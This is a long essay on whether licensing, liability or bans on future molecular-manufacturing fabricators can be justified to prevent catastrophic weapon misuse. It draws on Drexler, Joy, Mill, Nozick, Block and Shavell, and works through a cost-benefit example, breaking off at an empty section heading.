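# Can government regulation be justified as protection against catastrophic misuse of technology, such as nanotechnology weapons?

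## The dispute and the technology it concerns

A dual-use technology can be used for both peaceful and harmful ends. Most technologies are dual-use, and most are easy to handle in law. Courts punish stabbings, for example, while shops go on selling kitchen knives. The harder cases are technologies with wide peaceful uses that could also let a small group kill very many people. Governments already restrict some of these, such as dangerous pathogens and the materials for nuclear bombs. Since the 1980s, engineers, philosophers and security specialists have argued about another possible case, molecular manufacturing, which nobody has yet built. They disagree about whether the chance that someone will one day make weapons with it justifies restrictions on everyone else.

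Suppose a company builds and sells a general-purpose molecular fabricator, a machine that sits on a kitchen counter and turns simple chemicals into almost any object described by a digital design. Nearly all the buyers want cheap electronics, spare parts or medicine, but one of them might build a weapon that could kill everyone in a city. The seller can't tell from the purchase which buyer that is. A shopkeeper who sells poison at least knows that it is poison, but the same fabricator can make a laptop or a weapon, depending on the design the buyer loads at home.

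The dispute is over whether the police should wait until a buyer of such technology shows an intent to harm, or the government should restrict every buyer from the start. Those who would wait rely on intent-based law, which applies only to people who intend, attempt, assist or commit harm. They think existing laws on terrorism and weapons of mass destruction are enough, and that harmless buyers should keep their freedom. Their opponents want advance controls, such as licences and customer screening, which apply to everyone who handles a technology, whatever their intent, before any harm occurs. They think the weapon may already exist by the time a buyer's intent shows.

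### Molecular manufacturing and the nanotechnology in shops

Molecular manufacturing is the proposed use of machines to build products by placing molecules precisely. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler first described it in detail in the 1980s, and other writers call it molecular nanotechology or atomically precise manufacturing. *Nanoethics as a Discipline?*, a 2007 essay in The New Atlantis, summarises the hope as a personal factory the size of a microwave oven that converts raw materials into things as complex as a laptop. *Working with Nanotechnology*, a chapter of *Unbounding the Future* by Drexler and his co-authors, describes an imagined workshop the size of a large living room, where two people, Carl and Maria, can make almost anything. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler helped to found, keeps the chapter online.

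In early accounts of such a factory, vast numbers of microscopic replicators, machines that can build copies of themselves, would first multiply and then assemble the product. *The Security Implications of Nanotechnology*, a draft report for the NATO Parliamentary Assembly (Ibrügger, 2005), describes another design as more plausible. In it, the smallest robots would join molecules into tiny parts, and successively larger robots would join those into bigger parts until the object was finished. A nanotechnology weapon is therefore any weapon that molecular manufacturing would make possible or far cheaper, whether or not it replicates. This includes a cloud of self-copying machines, but also a familiar kind of drone if a fabricator could make ten thousand of them in a week.

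Hardly any products now sold as nanotechnology work this way. The New Atlantis essay mentions cosmetics, stain-resistant clothing and antibacterial food containers, all of which use very small particles or specially engineered materials and belong to materials science. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker that studied the subject as a possible source of global catastrophe, also excluded from this category carbon nanotubes, DNA origami (folding DNA into shapes) and scanning tunnelling microscopes, because none of them allows programmable manufacture of objects large enough to see.

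Regulatory disputes over nanomaterials concern poisoning and pollution. In 2006 the city of Berkeley, California, began requiring companies that used or studied nanomaterials there to disclose the nature of their work, and an advocacy group, ETC Group, wanted a complete moratorium on synthetic nanoparticles. These are questions of product safety, and answering them does not settle any question about weapons. Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a two-man organisation that studied molecular manufacturing, told GiveWell (2014), a charity evaluator, that the risks of current nanotechnology were most likely not catastrophic. According to *Nanotechnology as global catastrophic risk*, most nanoscale technologies likewise do not appear to pose a significant global danger, but molecular manufacturing may pose several.

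Researchers have not yet achieved molecular manufacturing. Umbrello and Baum (2018), in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, wrote that it did not exist and might not be feasible. Experimenters have since carried out some of its elementary steps. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used specially designed molecules as tools to place carbon atoms, two at a time, at chosen sites on a silicon surface. The basic step worked in 184 of 197 attempts. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026), from the same Canadian company, adds the removal of single silicon atoms.

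These experiments show real control over chemistry, but they are a long way from a fabricator. The largest pattern that Cowie and colleagues reported contains 18 carbon atoms, while a gram of carbon holds about 5 × 10²². They worked at four degrees above absolute zero. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, a sympathetic account of the experiments, acknowledges that they do not amount to a molecular assembler. Whether the weapons are physically possible is a separate engineering question. The dispute over law can start before that question is answered, because the two sides disagree partly about how much a government may do about a danger it cannot yet confirm.

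### Accident, misuse and war

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the book that brought molecular manufacturing to general readers, Drexler warned of replicators like bacteria, only tougher, that could spread like pollen and reduce the living world to dust within days. He thought they might be too small and too quick to stop unless people had prepared. Readers came to call this the grey goo problem. The name covers both a replicator's accidental escape from a laboratory and its deliberate release, which are quite different events. Drexler later told Open Philanthropy (2015) that *Engines of Creation* had used a less conservative standard of proof than his technical book *Nanosystems*, which is a reason for caution when later writers treat the scenario as a forecast.

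In the Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*, another chapter of *Unbounding the Future*, Drexler and his co-authors distinguished accidents from deliberate abuse. They argued that a runaway accident was unlikely for engineering reasons. A factory replicator would depend on a tank of specially chosen chemicals, as a car depends on petrol. To survive outdoors, it would have to find its own fuel and make every part from whatever lay around. Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist whom they quote, points out that such a machine would be harder to design and less efficient. Bacteria live this way because they would otherwise die, but a manufacturer has no reason to build a machine that does. A factory machine that escaped and multiplied in the wild would be about as likely as a car that learned to refuel from tree sap. Drexler and Phoenix went further in a 2004 journal paper. *Nanotechnology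 pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004) reports that Drexler now held that large-scale molecular manufacturing needs no self-replicating machines, though runaway replicators remained possible in theory. The Foresight Institute also issued a release, *Drexler calms fears of runaway replicators* (2004).

The argument is persuasive about accidents but gives almost no reassurance about malice, because it relies on sensible engineers having no reason to go to the trouble of making a machine that forages. Someone who wants to destroy things does have a reason. *Unbounding the Future* therefore concludes that the chief danger is abuse. It argues that if anyone were free to build anything, somebody would sooner or later build a dangerous replicator and release it, "if only out of sheer spite".

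They did not think that day was close. Governments, they noted, had used nuclear and chemical weapons on Hiroshima, Nagasaki and the Kurds of Iraq, while no terrorist group had destroyed a city with either, even though nerve gas is not especially hard to make. As long as nanotechnology weapons were even harder to make, they argued, terrorism would not be the main worry. They also expected warning signs, because causes attract protesters before stone-throwers, and letter bombs come before car bombs. This supports waiting for intent to show, but it is a guess about how violent movements develop, and it applies poorly to a lone attacker with no movement behind him. They also wrote before the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995.

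War between states is a separate problem. Ibrügger quotes Admiral David Jeremiah, a former vice-chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, who said in 1995 that molecular manufacturing had more potential than nuclear weapons to upset the balance of power. Mark Gubrud, in an essay in the Foresight Institute's archive, feared that warning and decision times would shrink until governments lost control of a crisis. Licences and criminal trials can do little to prevent this, since a government cannot usefully license itself. The remedies are treaties and inspection.

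The subject here is deliberate misuse by individuals and groups, but states are also relevant. A weapon that a government develops may later reach people who could never have designed it, and a government that monitors every fabricator in the country gains a power that it too may abuse.

### Joy's essay

For over a decade this discussion stayed mostly among enthusiasts. Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought it to a wide audience in April 2000 with his *Wired* magazine essay *Why the future doesn't need us*. Joy (2000) grouped nanotechnology with genetic engineering and robotics and argued that all three differ from twentieth-century weapons technologies in who can use them.

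A nuclear bomb requires rare materials and, for a time at least, required closely guarded information. Biological and chemical weapons programmes tended to need large-scale activity. These requirements create bottlenecks, meaning scarce materials, facilities or suppliers that an attacker needs and a government can watch. Joy thought the new technologies would have no bottlenecks because they would need neither large facilities nor rare materials. Knowledge alone would be enough to use them, and he called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Self-replication made the threat worse, because a replicator, unlike a bomb, can multiply. The technologies were also harder to contain because companies were developing them for the market, whereas governments had developed nuclear weapons in their own laboratories.

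Joy was also worried about lone attackers like Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who killed three people with home-made bombs over 17 years and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Kaczynski was a mathematician, and Joy remarked that we were lucky he was not a molecular biologist. Much of the essay's persuasiveness comes from this example, because Kaczynski was a real person who worked alone and evaded the police for all that time, and readers have only to imagine what he would have done with a more powerful weapon.

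Drexler had hoped for a defensive shield of protective machines that would work like an immune system for the biosphere. Joy rejected the idea because such a shield might attack the biosphere itself, and because nobody could build it in time anyway. He proposed relinquishment instead, which meant giving up the development of the most dangerous technologies and limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His precedent was the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons. As Joy reads it, the Americans saw that these weapons would be hard to create but easy to copy, so a country that invented them would be arming its enemies. He acknowledged that inspectors would have to check commercial laboratories and computer networks on an unprecedented scale, and that people would lose privacy and freedom of action. Many readers objected, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil,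 who in *Promise and Peril* (2000) preferred ethical guidelines and oversight.

Joy's timetable has not held up. He thought the breakthrough to working assemblers "quite likely within the next 20 years", and 26 years later the state of the art is a pattern of 18 atoms. His argument also has a gap, because knowledge alone would be enough only for someone who already had a fabricator. Until such machines are common, the need for one would limit who could misuse the technology, probably severely, given the equipment that today's experiments require. That limit would disappear if owners could use their fabricators to make more. Much therefore depends on whether the fabricators that reach the public can copy themselves, which a law could address.

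### What a government could do

If someone used the fabricator on the kitchen counter to make a weapon and attack people, the least a government could do is punish the attacker afterwards. This would leave harmless buyers alone but would not help anyone already killed. A government can also create preparatory offences, crimes that a person commits before the harm itself, such as conspiracy, attempt or possession of something for use as a weapon. These matter to the dispute because they show that intent-based law can apply before an attack. The police may arrest a buyer who has designed a weapon and chosen a target, but they need evidence of the buyer's intent, and somebody has to notice in time. That time may be short. Drexler and his co-authors expected molecular manufacturing to take a weapon from working prototype to mass production within days.

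Liability would make manufacturers, sellers or owners pay for the damage their machines do, even if they didn't intend it. Nobody would need permission to buy or sell the machines, but the threat of a lawsuit would give companies a reason to be careful about their customers and designs. That threat weakens when the possible damage far exceeds what a company could pay.

With licensing and screening, the government starts to restrict people who have done nothing wrong and intend no harm. How heavily it restricts them depends on the design of the rules. Merkle would confine special regulation to machines that can replicate and leave the rest to ordinary law. The last part of the Foresight Institute chapter on abuse suggests selling the public only limited fabricators, which could make a wide range of approved products but not copy themselves. Researchers could still build whatever they liked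 inside microscopic sealed laboratories from which only information could leave. This is an ingenious way to keep research free, but a weapon design is also information, so the scheme's safety would depend on the limits built into the machines outside. Phoenix and Treder (2003), in *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology*, proposed a self-contained factory under central control, which they thought people could use widely without inherent danger. Buyers would keep most of the benefits, but everyone would have to trust whoever held the controls.

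*Unbounding the Future* argues that such rules should be loose, because if people have to break a rule to get anything done, they will work in secret and lose respect for the law. It predicts that someone will eventually get round the rules, and it describes the purpose of regulation as gaining time to build defences.

The strictest option is a ban on selling fabricators, on making them or, as Joy wanted, on some of the research that leads to them. Under a ban, officials don't have to tell good buyers from bad ones. But a ban also deprives everyone of the cheap electronics and the medicine, and it works only if other countries join in. That is one reason Treder and Phoenix, in *Small Machines, Big Choices*, thought some form of international regulation might be necessary.

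Almost everyone in the dispute accepts punishment and preparatory offences, and few people now agree with Joy that research should be given up. The two sides disagree about the measures between these. Defenders of intent-based law stop at preparatory offences, though some would add liability, because none of these measures requires a person who plans no harm to get permission. Defenders of advance controls also want licences and screening, which would require even harmless buyers to get permission first.

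## When may the law restrict people who intend no harm?

A government can justify jailing a murderer by what he did, but it needs another justification for making a harmless buyer apply for a licence. Philosophers have mostly appealed to the rights of the people whom the buyer might endanger, while economists have compared the cost of the harm with the cost of preventing it. Most writers in both fields were thinking of ordinary dangers such as poisons, cars and factories, and some of their conclusions change when the danger is the destruction of a city.

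### Mill on the sale of poisons

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill discussed this problem in the last chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), using poison as his example. He held that society may interfere with a person only to prevent harm to others, and that a risk of such harm can justify interference but does not always do so. Limits on the sale of poison troubled him because they restrict the freedom of buyers, who may want it for a good reason.

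Mill accepted that governments should take precautions against crime as well as punish it. He wrote that anyone who sees a person plainly preparing a crime may step in, and modern preparatory offences rest on the same reasoning. But he thought officials could abuse a power to prevent far more easily than a power to punish, because almost anything a free person does makes some crime easier. For instance, a poisoner benefits from learning chemistry and a burglar from walking around after dark.

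Mill would have banned poison if people used it only for murder. But they also used it for innocent purposes, such as killing rats, and a ban would prevent those uses too. He thought the law could instead require a warning label, since no buyer could want to be unaware that the product is poisonous. But it should not demand a doctor's certificate for every purchase, because that would make poison always expensive, and sometimes impossible, to get for legitimate uses.

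Mill preferred a register of poison sales. The seller would record the time, the buyer's name and address, and the exact item and quantity sold. He would also ask what the poison was for and record the answer. If the buyer had no prescription, the law might require a witness. Mill called this "preappointed evidence", the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's term for evidence collected before anyone knows whether there will be a crime. The register would delay honest buyers by only a few minutes and would help investigators trace a poisoner.

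Mill therefore partly agrees with each side of the dispute. His register is an advance control, since it applies to every buyer, but a very light one, because buyers don't need permission.

Mill's remarks on alcohol, in the same chapter, suggest which restrictions he would have accepted. He would let only people of known respectability sell drink for consumption on the premises, and he would put special restrictions on a man who had already committed violence while drunk. He would not reduce the number of pubs just to make drink harder to get, because this inconveniences everyone on account of the few who would misuse alcohol. By analogy, he might have licensed the sellers of fabricators and barred buyers with violent records, but objected to keeping the machines scarce. The analogy is loose, though, because he considered drunkenness mainly the drinker's own business.

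Mill's register of poison sales would work badly against weapons of mass killing. It works by making detection likely, so it deters only a poisoner who wants to get away with it, and the police usually consult it after somebody has died. That may be tolerable when there is only one victim. A register of fabricator sales would also be of little use, because it would show only that a great many people owned a fabricator. To provide comparable evidence, the machine would have to record every design its owner loaded at home, which is far more intrusive than a shopkeeper's ledger. Mill also rejected requiring a doctor's certificate after weighing the trouble it would cause honest buyers, but he didn't consider whether that trouble would be justified if one buyer in a million could kill a million people.

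### Nozick on risk and compensation

The American philosopher Robert Nozick started from a stricter view of rights in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He held that only a minimal state is legitimate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* describes this as a state that does no more than protect life, liberty, property and contract. He treated rights as side constraints, limits on what anyone may do even in pursuit of a good end. Suppose a mob will kill several people unless the authorities punish a man they know to be innocent. Punishing him would reduce the total number of rights violations, but Nozick would still oppose it because each person has only one life, and nobody may use it up for the benefit of others.

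This seems to rule out licences. But Nozick needed some power to restrict risky behaviour, because even a minimal state has to stop people from punishing their enemies privately. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) explains that private enforcement puts neighbours at risk of open conflict, or at least makes them afraid of it. So he had to explain how anyone may forbid an act that might do no harm.

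Nozick began by asking why the law forbids harmful acts at all, when it could let people commit them and pay for the damage. Part of his answer is that permitting such acts would cause fear. A man who slips outside a house, breaks his arm and collects $2,000 may seem lucky to his neighbour. But if a stranger tells the neighbour that he may break his arm next month and pay him $2,000 for it, the neighbour will spend the month afraid. Other people will be afraid too, and nobody will compensate those whom the stranger never attacks. Some injuries may also be impossible to compensate. Both reasons apply strongly to mass murder, since nobody can compensate the dead and everyone within reach has cause to be afraid.

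Nozick found small risks harder to deal with. Every train exposes passers-by to some danger, and a society that banned all such risks could not function. One solution is that an act violates a person's rights once its expected harm (the probability of the harm multiplied by its size) exceeds a fixed amount, but Nozick found no principled way to set that amount. The natural-rights tradition holds that stealing even a penny violates a right, and a one-in-a-million chance of a $10,000 injury has an expected harm of a penny. A limit set there would forbid almost everything, and any higher limit would look arbitrary.

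Instead Nozick considered an epileptic who wants to drive. The man might never hurt anyone, but nobody can know that in advance, and Nozick asked why he alone should bear the burden of other people's uncertainty. Under Nozick's principle of compensation, the public may forbid the man to drive, but it must make up for the disadvantage, for example by paying for taxis. It owes nothing to someone who wants to play Russian roulette on his neighbours, or to a manufacturer who has other profitable methods but prefers an unusually dangerous one, since neither loses a normal part of life. The principle also includes a rough economic test. If the extra safety is worth less to the public than the ban costs the people it restrains, the public won't be willing to compensate them, and there will be no ban.

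Like the epileptic, harmless fabricator buyers bear a burden only because nobody can tell them from the dangerous ones. On this principle, a government could restrict them if it compensated them for that burden. Nozick thought minor requirements would be easy to compensate for, and that the public should perhaps pay for them even when they caused no real disadvantage.

Unlike an epileptic having a seizure, an attacker decides to act, and Nozick gave this difference great weight in a later chapter. Suppose a country has set a device to go off next week, with a small chance of destroying its neighbour. The neighbour may strike first, because the harm could happen without any further decision. It may not strike merely because the country is growing stronger and might, with the same probability, decide to attack some day. Nozick tentatively concluded that the law may not forbid an act that can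 cause harm only if the person later makes a major decision to do wrong, except when the person already plans the act as a step towards that wrong.

He applied this to what he called preventive restraint, which included both gun control and locking people up because they seem dangerous. Even where such restraint could be legitimate, he thought the public would have to compensate the people it restrained, and that for detention this might require something like a guarded resort hotel. He concluded that the two conditions together left "little, if any, scope" for preventive restraint.

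Applied to molecular manufacturing, this principle would let the government restrict a machine that might run out of control, because it could do harm without any further human decision, but not a reliable fabricator that is harmless until its owner decides to make a weapon. This result is odd, because the engineers who have thought most about the technology consider deliberate abuse the greater danger.

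Nozick addressed part of this difficulty by imagining an objector who asks why people must wait until someone does wrong if by then they will be too weak to resist. He replied that requiring them to wait isn't absurd if the other side's early steps are harmless and taken for good reasons. This rule is hard but bearable in his own example, where waiting leaves one party weaker against a rival, but much less bearable if waiting may leave that party dead. His theory doesn't strictly require waiting in such a case, because in a footnote on side constraints he left open whether people may violate them to avoid "catastrophic moral horror". That open question covers nanotechnology weapons, if anyone can build them.

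Other libertarians think Nozick conceded too much. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, argues that Nozick's justification of the minimal state fails at every step. If Warren is right, Nozick gives believers in natural rights no sound argument for a police force, let alone a licensing office.

*Preventive Justice* (2014), by the Oxford legal scholars Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner, examines laws that coerce people in order to prevent future harm. Ashworth and Zedner accept that the state has a duty to protect people, but insist that it must treat them as responsible agents who may still decide not to do wrong. They are therefore wary of detaining people for what they are predicted to do, and of criminalising possession or early preparation that is remote from any injury. Their concern also applies to licensing, which is milder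 than detention but still has to be enforced with penalties. Those penalties may fall on a hobbyist who kept an unregistered fabricator and never meant to hurt anyone.

### Weapons that nobody can aim

Some libertarians decide what the law may restrict by looking at the weapon rather than its owner. In *Toward a Universal Libertarian Theory of Gun (Weapon) Control*, Walter Block and Matthew Block (2000) start from the rule that nobody may use or threaten force against other people or their property. A man who keeps a pistol in a drawer does neither. He creates some danger, but so does anyone who owns a car or a pair of scissors. The obvious objection is that the same reasoning would allow someone to keep a bazooka, a tank, or even a nuclear bomb in a city basement.

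For Block and Block, the answer depends on whether the owner could confine the weapon's destruction to an aggressor. Someone can aim a bazooka at an attacker, but a hydrogen bomb set off in a city would kill bystanders, so the law may forbid people to keep one there. Which weapons are permissible depends on how crowded the place is. If a thousand people lived evenly spaced across Jupiter, each could keep an atom bomb at home, while in a world as crowded as a telephone booth the law could ban pistols. They make no exception for an art lover who wants an armed bomb only to contemplate it, though he may have the casing.

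This argument does not depend on intent, which makes it unusual among defences of liberty. A libertarian who accepts it can support at least one restriction on nanotechnology weapons before they are used. A replicator that spread through the open air would kill whoever was in its path, so the law could forbid anyone to own one, whatever their stated purpose.

The test works less well on weapons that are small and accurate. Ten thousand cheap drones, each able to find and kill one chosen person, would pass because their owner could in principle send all of them against aggressors. Yet they could kill more people than many bombs that fail the test. The test measures how precisely a weapon kills but not how many people it can kill, which also matters to a government worried about catastrophe.

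It also gives no clear answer about the fabricator, which isn't a weapon until someone uses it to make one. Block and Block defend power stations, aircraft and laboratories that handle deadly viruses because no reasonable person regards them as weapons, even though an accident with any of them could kill bystanders. A fabricator would probably pass for the same reason. But they also discuss a bomb whose trigger is kept a mile away from the rest of it. A determined owner could soon put the two together if the law allowed this, but they see no obvious place for a ban to stop before it covers stocks of copper and zinc. They admit that they have no solution beyond the judgement of a reasonable person in the circumstances. A fabricator is a more extreme case of the same problem, because the missing part may be just a file.

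### Liability or regulation

Economists ask which rules would leave people with the smallest total cost, counting both the harm and the precautions against it. The American economist and legal scholar Steven Shavell applied this to a choice between liability and safety regulation, which sets a standard beforehand. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors that decide between them:

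- whether the government or the private party knows more about the risk
- whether the injurer could pay for all the harm
- whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit
- how much each system costs to run

He worked out the mathematics in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). Suppose someone spends an amount *x* on care. The probability of an accident is *p*(*x*), which falls as *x* rises, and an accident would do harm *h*. The best level of care for society is the one that makes the total of precaution and expected harm as small as possible:

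*x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*

Under liability, people consider only what they expect to pay. They can't pay more than their assets, *y*, and the victims sue with some probability *q*. So they choose the level of care that minimises a different total:

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × (the smaller of *h* and *y*)

Liability works perfectly if the injurer can pay for all the harm and is certain to be sued, because he then expects to pay as much as the harm he causes. Otherwise people take too little care. Suppose a fabricator owner worth $1 million leaves the machine where a terrorist can get at it. If the resulting attack does $10 trillion of damage and there is an even chance of a lawsuit, he expects to pay $500,000, which is one twenty-millionth of the harm. He will therefore guard the machine about as carefully as he would guard against losing $500,000. A manufacturer with $100 billion in assets would have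 more reason to take care, but could still pay for only 1% of the damage. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

Regulation has a different weakness. Because the regulator can't see how much risk each person creates, Shavell assumes it sets one standard for everyone, suited to the average risk. Careful owners of safe machines then take more precautions than they should, and the most dangerous owners take too few. Liability alone is best if injurers can pay in full and can't escape suit. Regulation alone is best if their assets, or the chance of a suit, are low enough. Between these cases, it is best to combine the two. The standard can be looser than it would be without liability, because the threat of a lawsuit makes riskier parties take more precautions than it requires.

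Ordinary fabricator owners would be close to the kind of case that calls for regulation alone, at least for catastrophic harm. Large manufacturers might fall between that case and one that calls for liability alone, which is an argument for both licensing them and holding them liable.

The other two factors are less favourable to regulation. A manufacturer probably understands its own machine better than any official does. In an extension of the model, however, Shavell supposes that the regulator knows something about the danger that private parties don't, and a government with secret intelligence about terrorists might be in that position. On running costs, Shavell's *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* points out that a court examines conduct only if harm occurs, while a regulator has to check it regardless. Relying on courts therefore saves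 a lot of money when the disaster is rare. Inspectors might visit 100,000 homes a year for centuries before a court heard its first case. But if that case involved the destruction of a city, the harm would outweigh the money saved on inspectors.

Regulation can also encourage useful activity in an industry. According to *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, courts make mistakes, and companies that fear an unpredictable judgment are less willing to enter a market or try new things. A safety standard can lead to more useful activity if meeting it also reduces or removes a company's liability. A company that sells fabricators might well prefer getting a licence to risking a ruinous lawsuit over something a customer did.

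Shavell's theory covers accidents, in which the injurers don't want the harm but dislike paying to prevent it. His results therefore apply to the makers, sellers and owners whose carelessness gives an attacker an opportunity, and any argument about the attacker has to be made separately.

### When punishment stops deterring

For the attacker, Nozick's discussion of punishment offers a simple formula. Let *G* be what a criminal gains if he gets away with the crime, and *p* the probability that the police catch him. If they do, he has to compensate the victim (*C*), go through the misery of arrest and trial (*D*), pay the costs of the proceedings (*E*) and suffer the punishment (*R*). The threat is likely to fail when

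*p* × (*C* + *D* + *E* + *R*) < (1 − *p*) × *G*

With ordinary crime, a government can respond to a low chance of arrest by raising the penalty. It has much less room to do this with mass murder, because it has only one criminal to punish. The most it can do is imprison him for life or, in some countries, execute him. It may already do that for a single killing, and if so, it has no additional penalty to deter him from killing more people.

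If an attacker expects to die in the attack, almost everything on the left side of the formula disappears. Even if the police are certain to identify him, a harsher sentence makes no difference to him because no court can try him after his death. His estate won't cover the damage either.

This is a serious weakness in any law that relies on threats, but intent-based law doesn't rely on them entirely. An accomplice or supplier may not want to die, and the prospect of prison can persuade such people to refuse to help or to inform on the attacker. An arrest for conspiracy also physically stops an attacker, even if he didn't fear it. But the police still have to find him in time, and a heavier sentence doesn't make that easier if he has no helpers to deter.

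### A worked example

Suppose 100,000 people own fabricators, and a licensing rule would cost each of them $200 a year in fees and lost time, or $20 million a year in total. Without the rule, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that somebody will use a fabricator for an attack that costs $10 trillion, which is equivalent to a million deaths if we value a life at $10 million. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real chance of such an attack.

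The expected loss is $10 trillion divided by 10,000, or $1 billion a year. The rule costs 2% of that, so it pays for itself if it reduces the chance of an attack by more than 2%. Even a rule that stopped only one attacker in twenty would be worthwhile. American courts have long used similar arithmetic to judge carelessness. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand wrote that a person who fails to take a precaution is negligent if the burden of taking it is less than the probability of the injury multiplied by its severity.

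The conclusion depends heavily on the probability:

| Yearly chance of an attack | Expected yearly loss | Reduction in the chance at which the rule breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion | 2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 million | 20% |
| 1 in 500,000 | $20 million | 100% |
| 1 in 10 million | $1 million | Impossible |

If the chance of an attack is 1 in 10 million a year, even a rule that prevented every attack would save $1 million a year on average, at a cost of $20 million. People who agree completely about ethics can therefore disagree about the law because one thinks the weapons are much less likely than the other does.

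An official who doesn't know which row is right has to weigh each one by how likely she thinks it is, not just use the most plausible. Suppose she is 90% confident that the chance is 1 in 10 million, but thinks there is a 10% possibility that it is 1 in 10,000. Her expected loss is about $101 million a year, nearly all of it from the less likely figure, and the rule is worth its cost if it cuts the danger by about 20%. If she gives the higher figure only a 1% possibility, the expected loss falls to about $11 million and the rule can't be worth its cost. A small doubt can therefore justify an inexpensive precaution, but she has to put a number on it. Writers such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, with his vulnerable world hypothesis, have described much larger disasters than this one, and without that number anyone could justify any rule by imagining a large enough disaster.

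The cost of the rule matters as well. If licences took months to obtain and cost each owner $20,000 a year in lost work, the total would be $2 billion a year, and the rule would fail even at 1 in 10,000. It would also fail if it kept a valuable enough medicine off the market.

A critic who starts from rights would object to the calculation itself, however it is refined. It weighs a $200 cost to each owner against other people's safety, as if a single person were accepting a small loss to avoid a greater one. Nozick denied that any such person exists. There are only separate owners, nearly all of whom will never hurt anybody, and the rule protects against a danger that comes from someone else's decision. The critic could add, with Mill, that every price increase is a prohibition for those who can't afford it.

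The calculation also sets no limit on what the government may do to reduce the danger. At a 1 in 10,000 chance, a measure that halved the danger would be worth $500 million a year. Suppose the government could achieve this by locking up 40 innocent people whom it merely suspected. Even if it valued each prisoner's lost freedom at $10 million a year, the benefit would exceed the cost by $100 million. Most people would consider this monstrous. They can hardly explain why by adjusting the figures, since the proposal would pass again under some other set of figures. This is the critic's best argument, and it shows that cost-benefit analysis needs limits from outside itself.

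The objection to jailing innocent people is weaker against the licence, because someone can oppose jailing them and still require them to fill in a form and pay a $200 fee. The people in the city also have rights. They never agreed to live with the risk, and Nozick admitted that he had no principled way to say how much risk one person may impose on another. A critic who rejects the whole calculation still has to decide whether a 1 in 10,000 chance is too much for the city's residents to bear, which is hard to do without considering the probability.

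Compensating the owners would meet part of the objection. If the city and its surroundings had 20 million residents, each could pay $1 a year to cover the whole $20 million, and the owners would be no worse off financially. But the owners would still have to ask permission, and people who think a peaceful person shouldn't have to would object mainly to that requirement rather than to the $200.

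## Arguments for acting only against malicious actors

The case for leaving harmless fabricator owners alone can rest on practical grounds rather than rights. Many of its supporters argue that attackers would ignore advance controls, while the controls would burden everyone else and hold back the people building defences. Some of these arguments are about banning research and others are about requiring a licence to sell or own a machine, and a strong objection to a ban may be weak against a licence.

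### Attackers don't ask for permission

The futurist Max More (2006), co-founder of a technology-promoting group called the Extropy Institute, argued that military and terrorist uses of nanotechnology may be the most worrying, but that regulation would help least against them. Terrorists would not submit their devices to the Food and Drug Administration or show them to the United Nations, so only honest companies would fill in the forms and wait for approval. More also feared that a worldwide regulator would end up imposing the most restrictive policies on everyone.

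He is right about rules that rely on people bringing their products to a regulator, as drug companies do. If the law required fabricator owners to submit every new design for approval, an owner with a weapon design would keep it secret.

But other rules don't need the attacker's cooperation. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *Safe Utilization of Nanotechnology* points out that a molecular manufacturing machine could either copy itself or make products, and that most of the products could do neither. It therefore recommends regulating the machines and treats the products as far less dangerous. Such a rule binds the company that builds the machines. The company has premises, bank accounts and a business to lose, so a government can make it limit what its machines produce or check who buys them. A terrorist can ignore the rule and still be unable to buy an unrestricted machine.

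This reply works only while the attacker needs a supplier. He might instead steal a machine, bribe an employee or build one himself. If fabricators can copy themselves, one unrestricted machine could eventually supply everybody who wanted one. More's objection would then apply to licences too, because only honest sellers would obey them.

### The burden of proof

Max More accepted that some restrictions might be needed, and asked what their drawbacks would be and how to get the most benefit from them. For such decisions he proposed replacing the precautionary principle, which appears in many environmental treaties, with the proactionary principle. Strong versions of the precautionary principle hold that a threat to health or the environment justifies precautions before science has established the cause, and that whoever proposes the activity must bear the burden of proof. *The Proactionary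 Principle* (2005), which grew out of an Extropy Institute meeting in 2004, puts that burden on anyone who wants to restrict a technology, and requires them to count the lost benefits as fully as the dangers.

Its main objection is that advocates of precaution imagine the worst case for a new technology and assume that going without it will do no harm. This is a fair criticism of some proposals to regulate fabricators. Nobody could prove that a general-purpose machine will never make a weapon, so a law requiring such proof would permanently ban the machine, and people would lose any medicines it might have made.

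Reversing the burden of proof creates the opposite difficulty. Until somebody builds a nanotechnology weapon, nobody can prove that the danger is real, and the first conclusive evidence might be an attack. The proactionary principle gives known threats priority over hypothetical ones, and allows restrictions only where the possible harm has "both significant probability and severity". It doesn't define "significant", so an official could reject a licensing scheme because a chance of 1 in 10,000 a year sounds insignificant. But the principle also recommends the measures with the highest payoff relative to their cost, and at those odds a cheap licensing scheme could easily be one of them. Its instructions therefore conflict when a disaster is very unlikely but very large, and most of the dispute over nanotechnology weapons is about such disasters.

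The principle's remedies are also better suited to smaller harms. It favors dealing with side effects through compensation and repair instead of prohibition, and it supports the common law approach of holding people liable in proportion to the risks they could foresee. These remedies may work for a polluted river, but not for a destroyed city. The principle also recommends learning by acting, which depends on people surviving their first mistakes. However, a licensing law would benefit from its proposal that every decision include a trigger for officials to reconsider it after enough time for conditions to have changed.

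### Why a ban on research would fail

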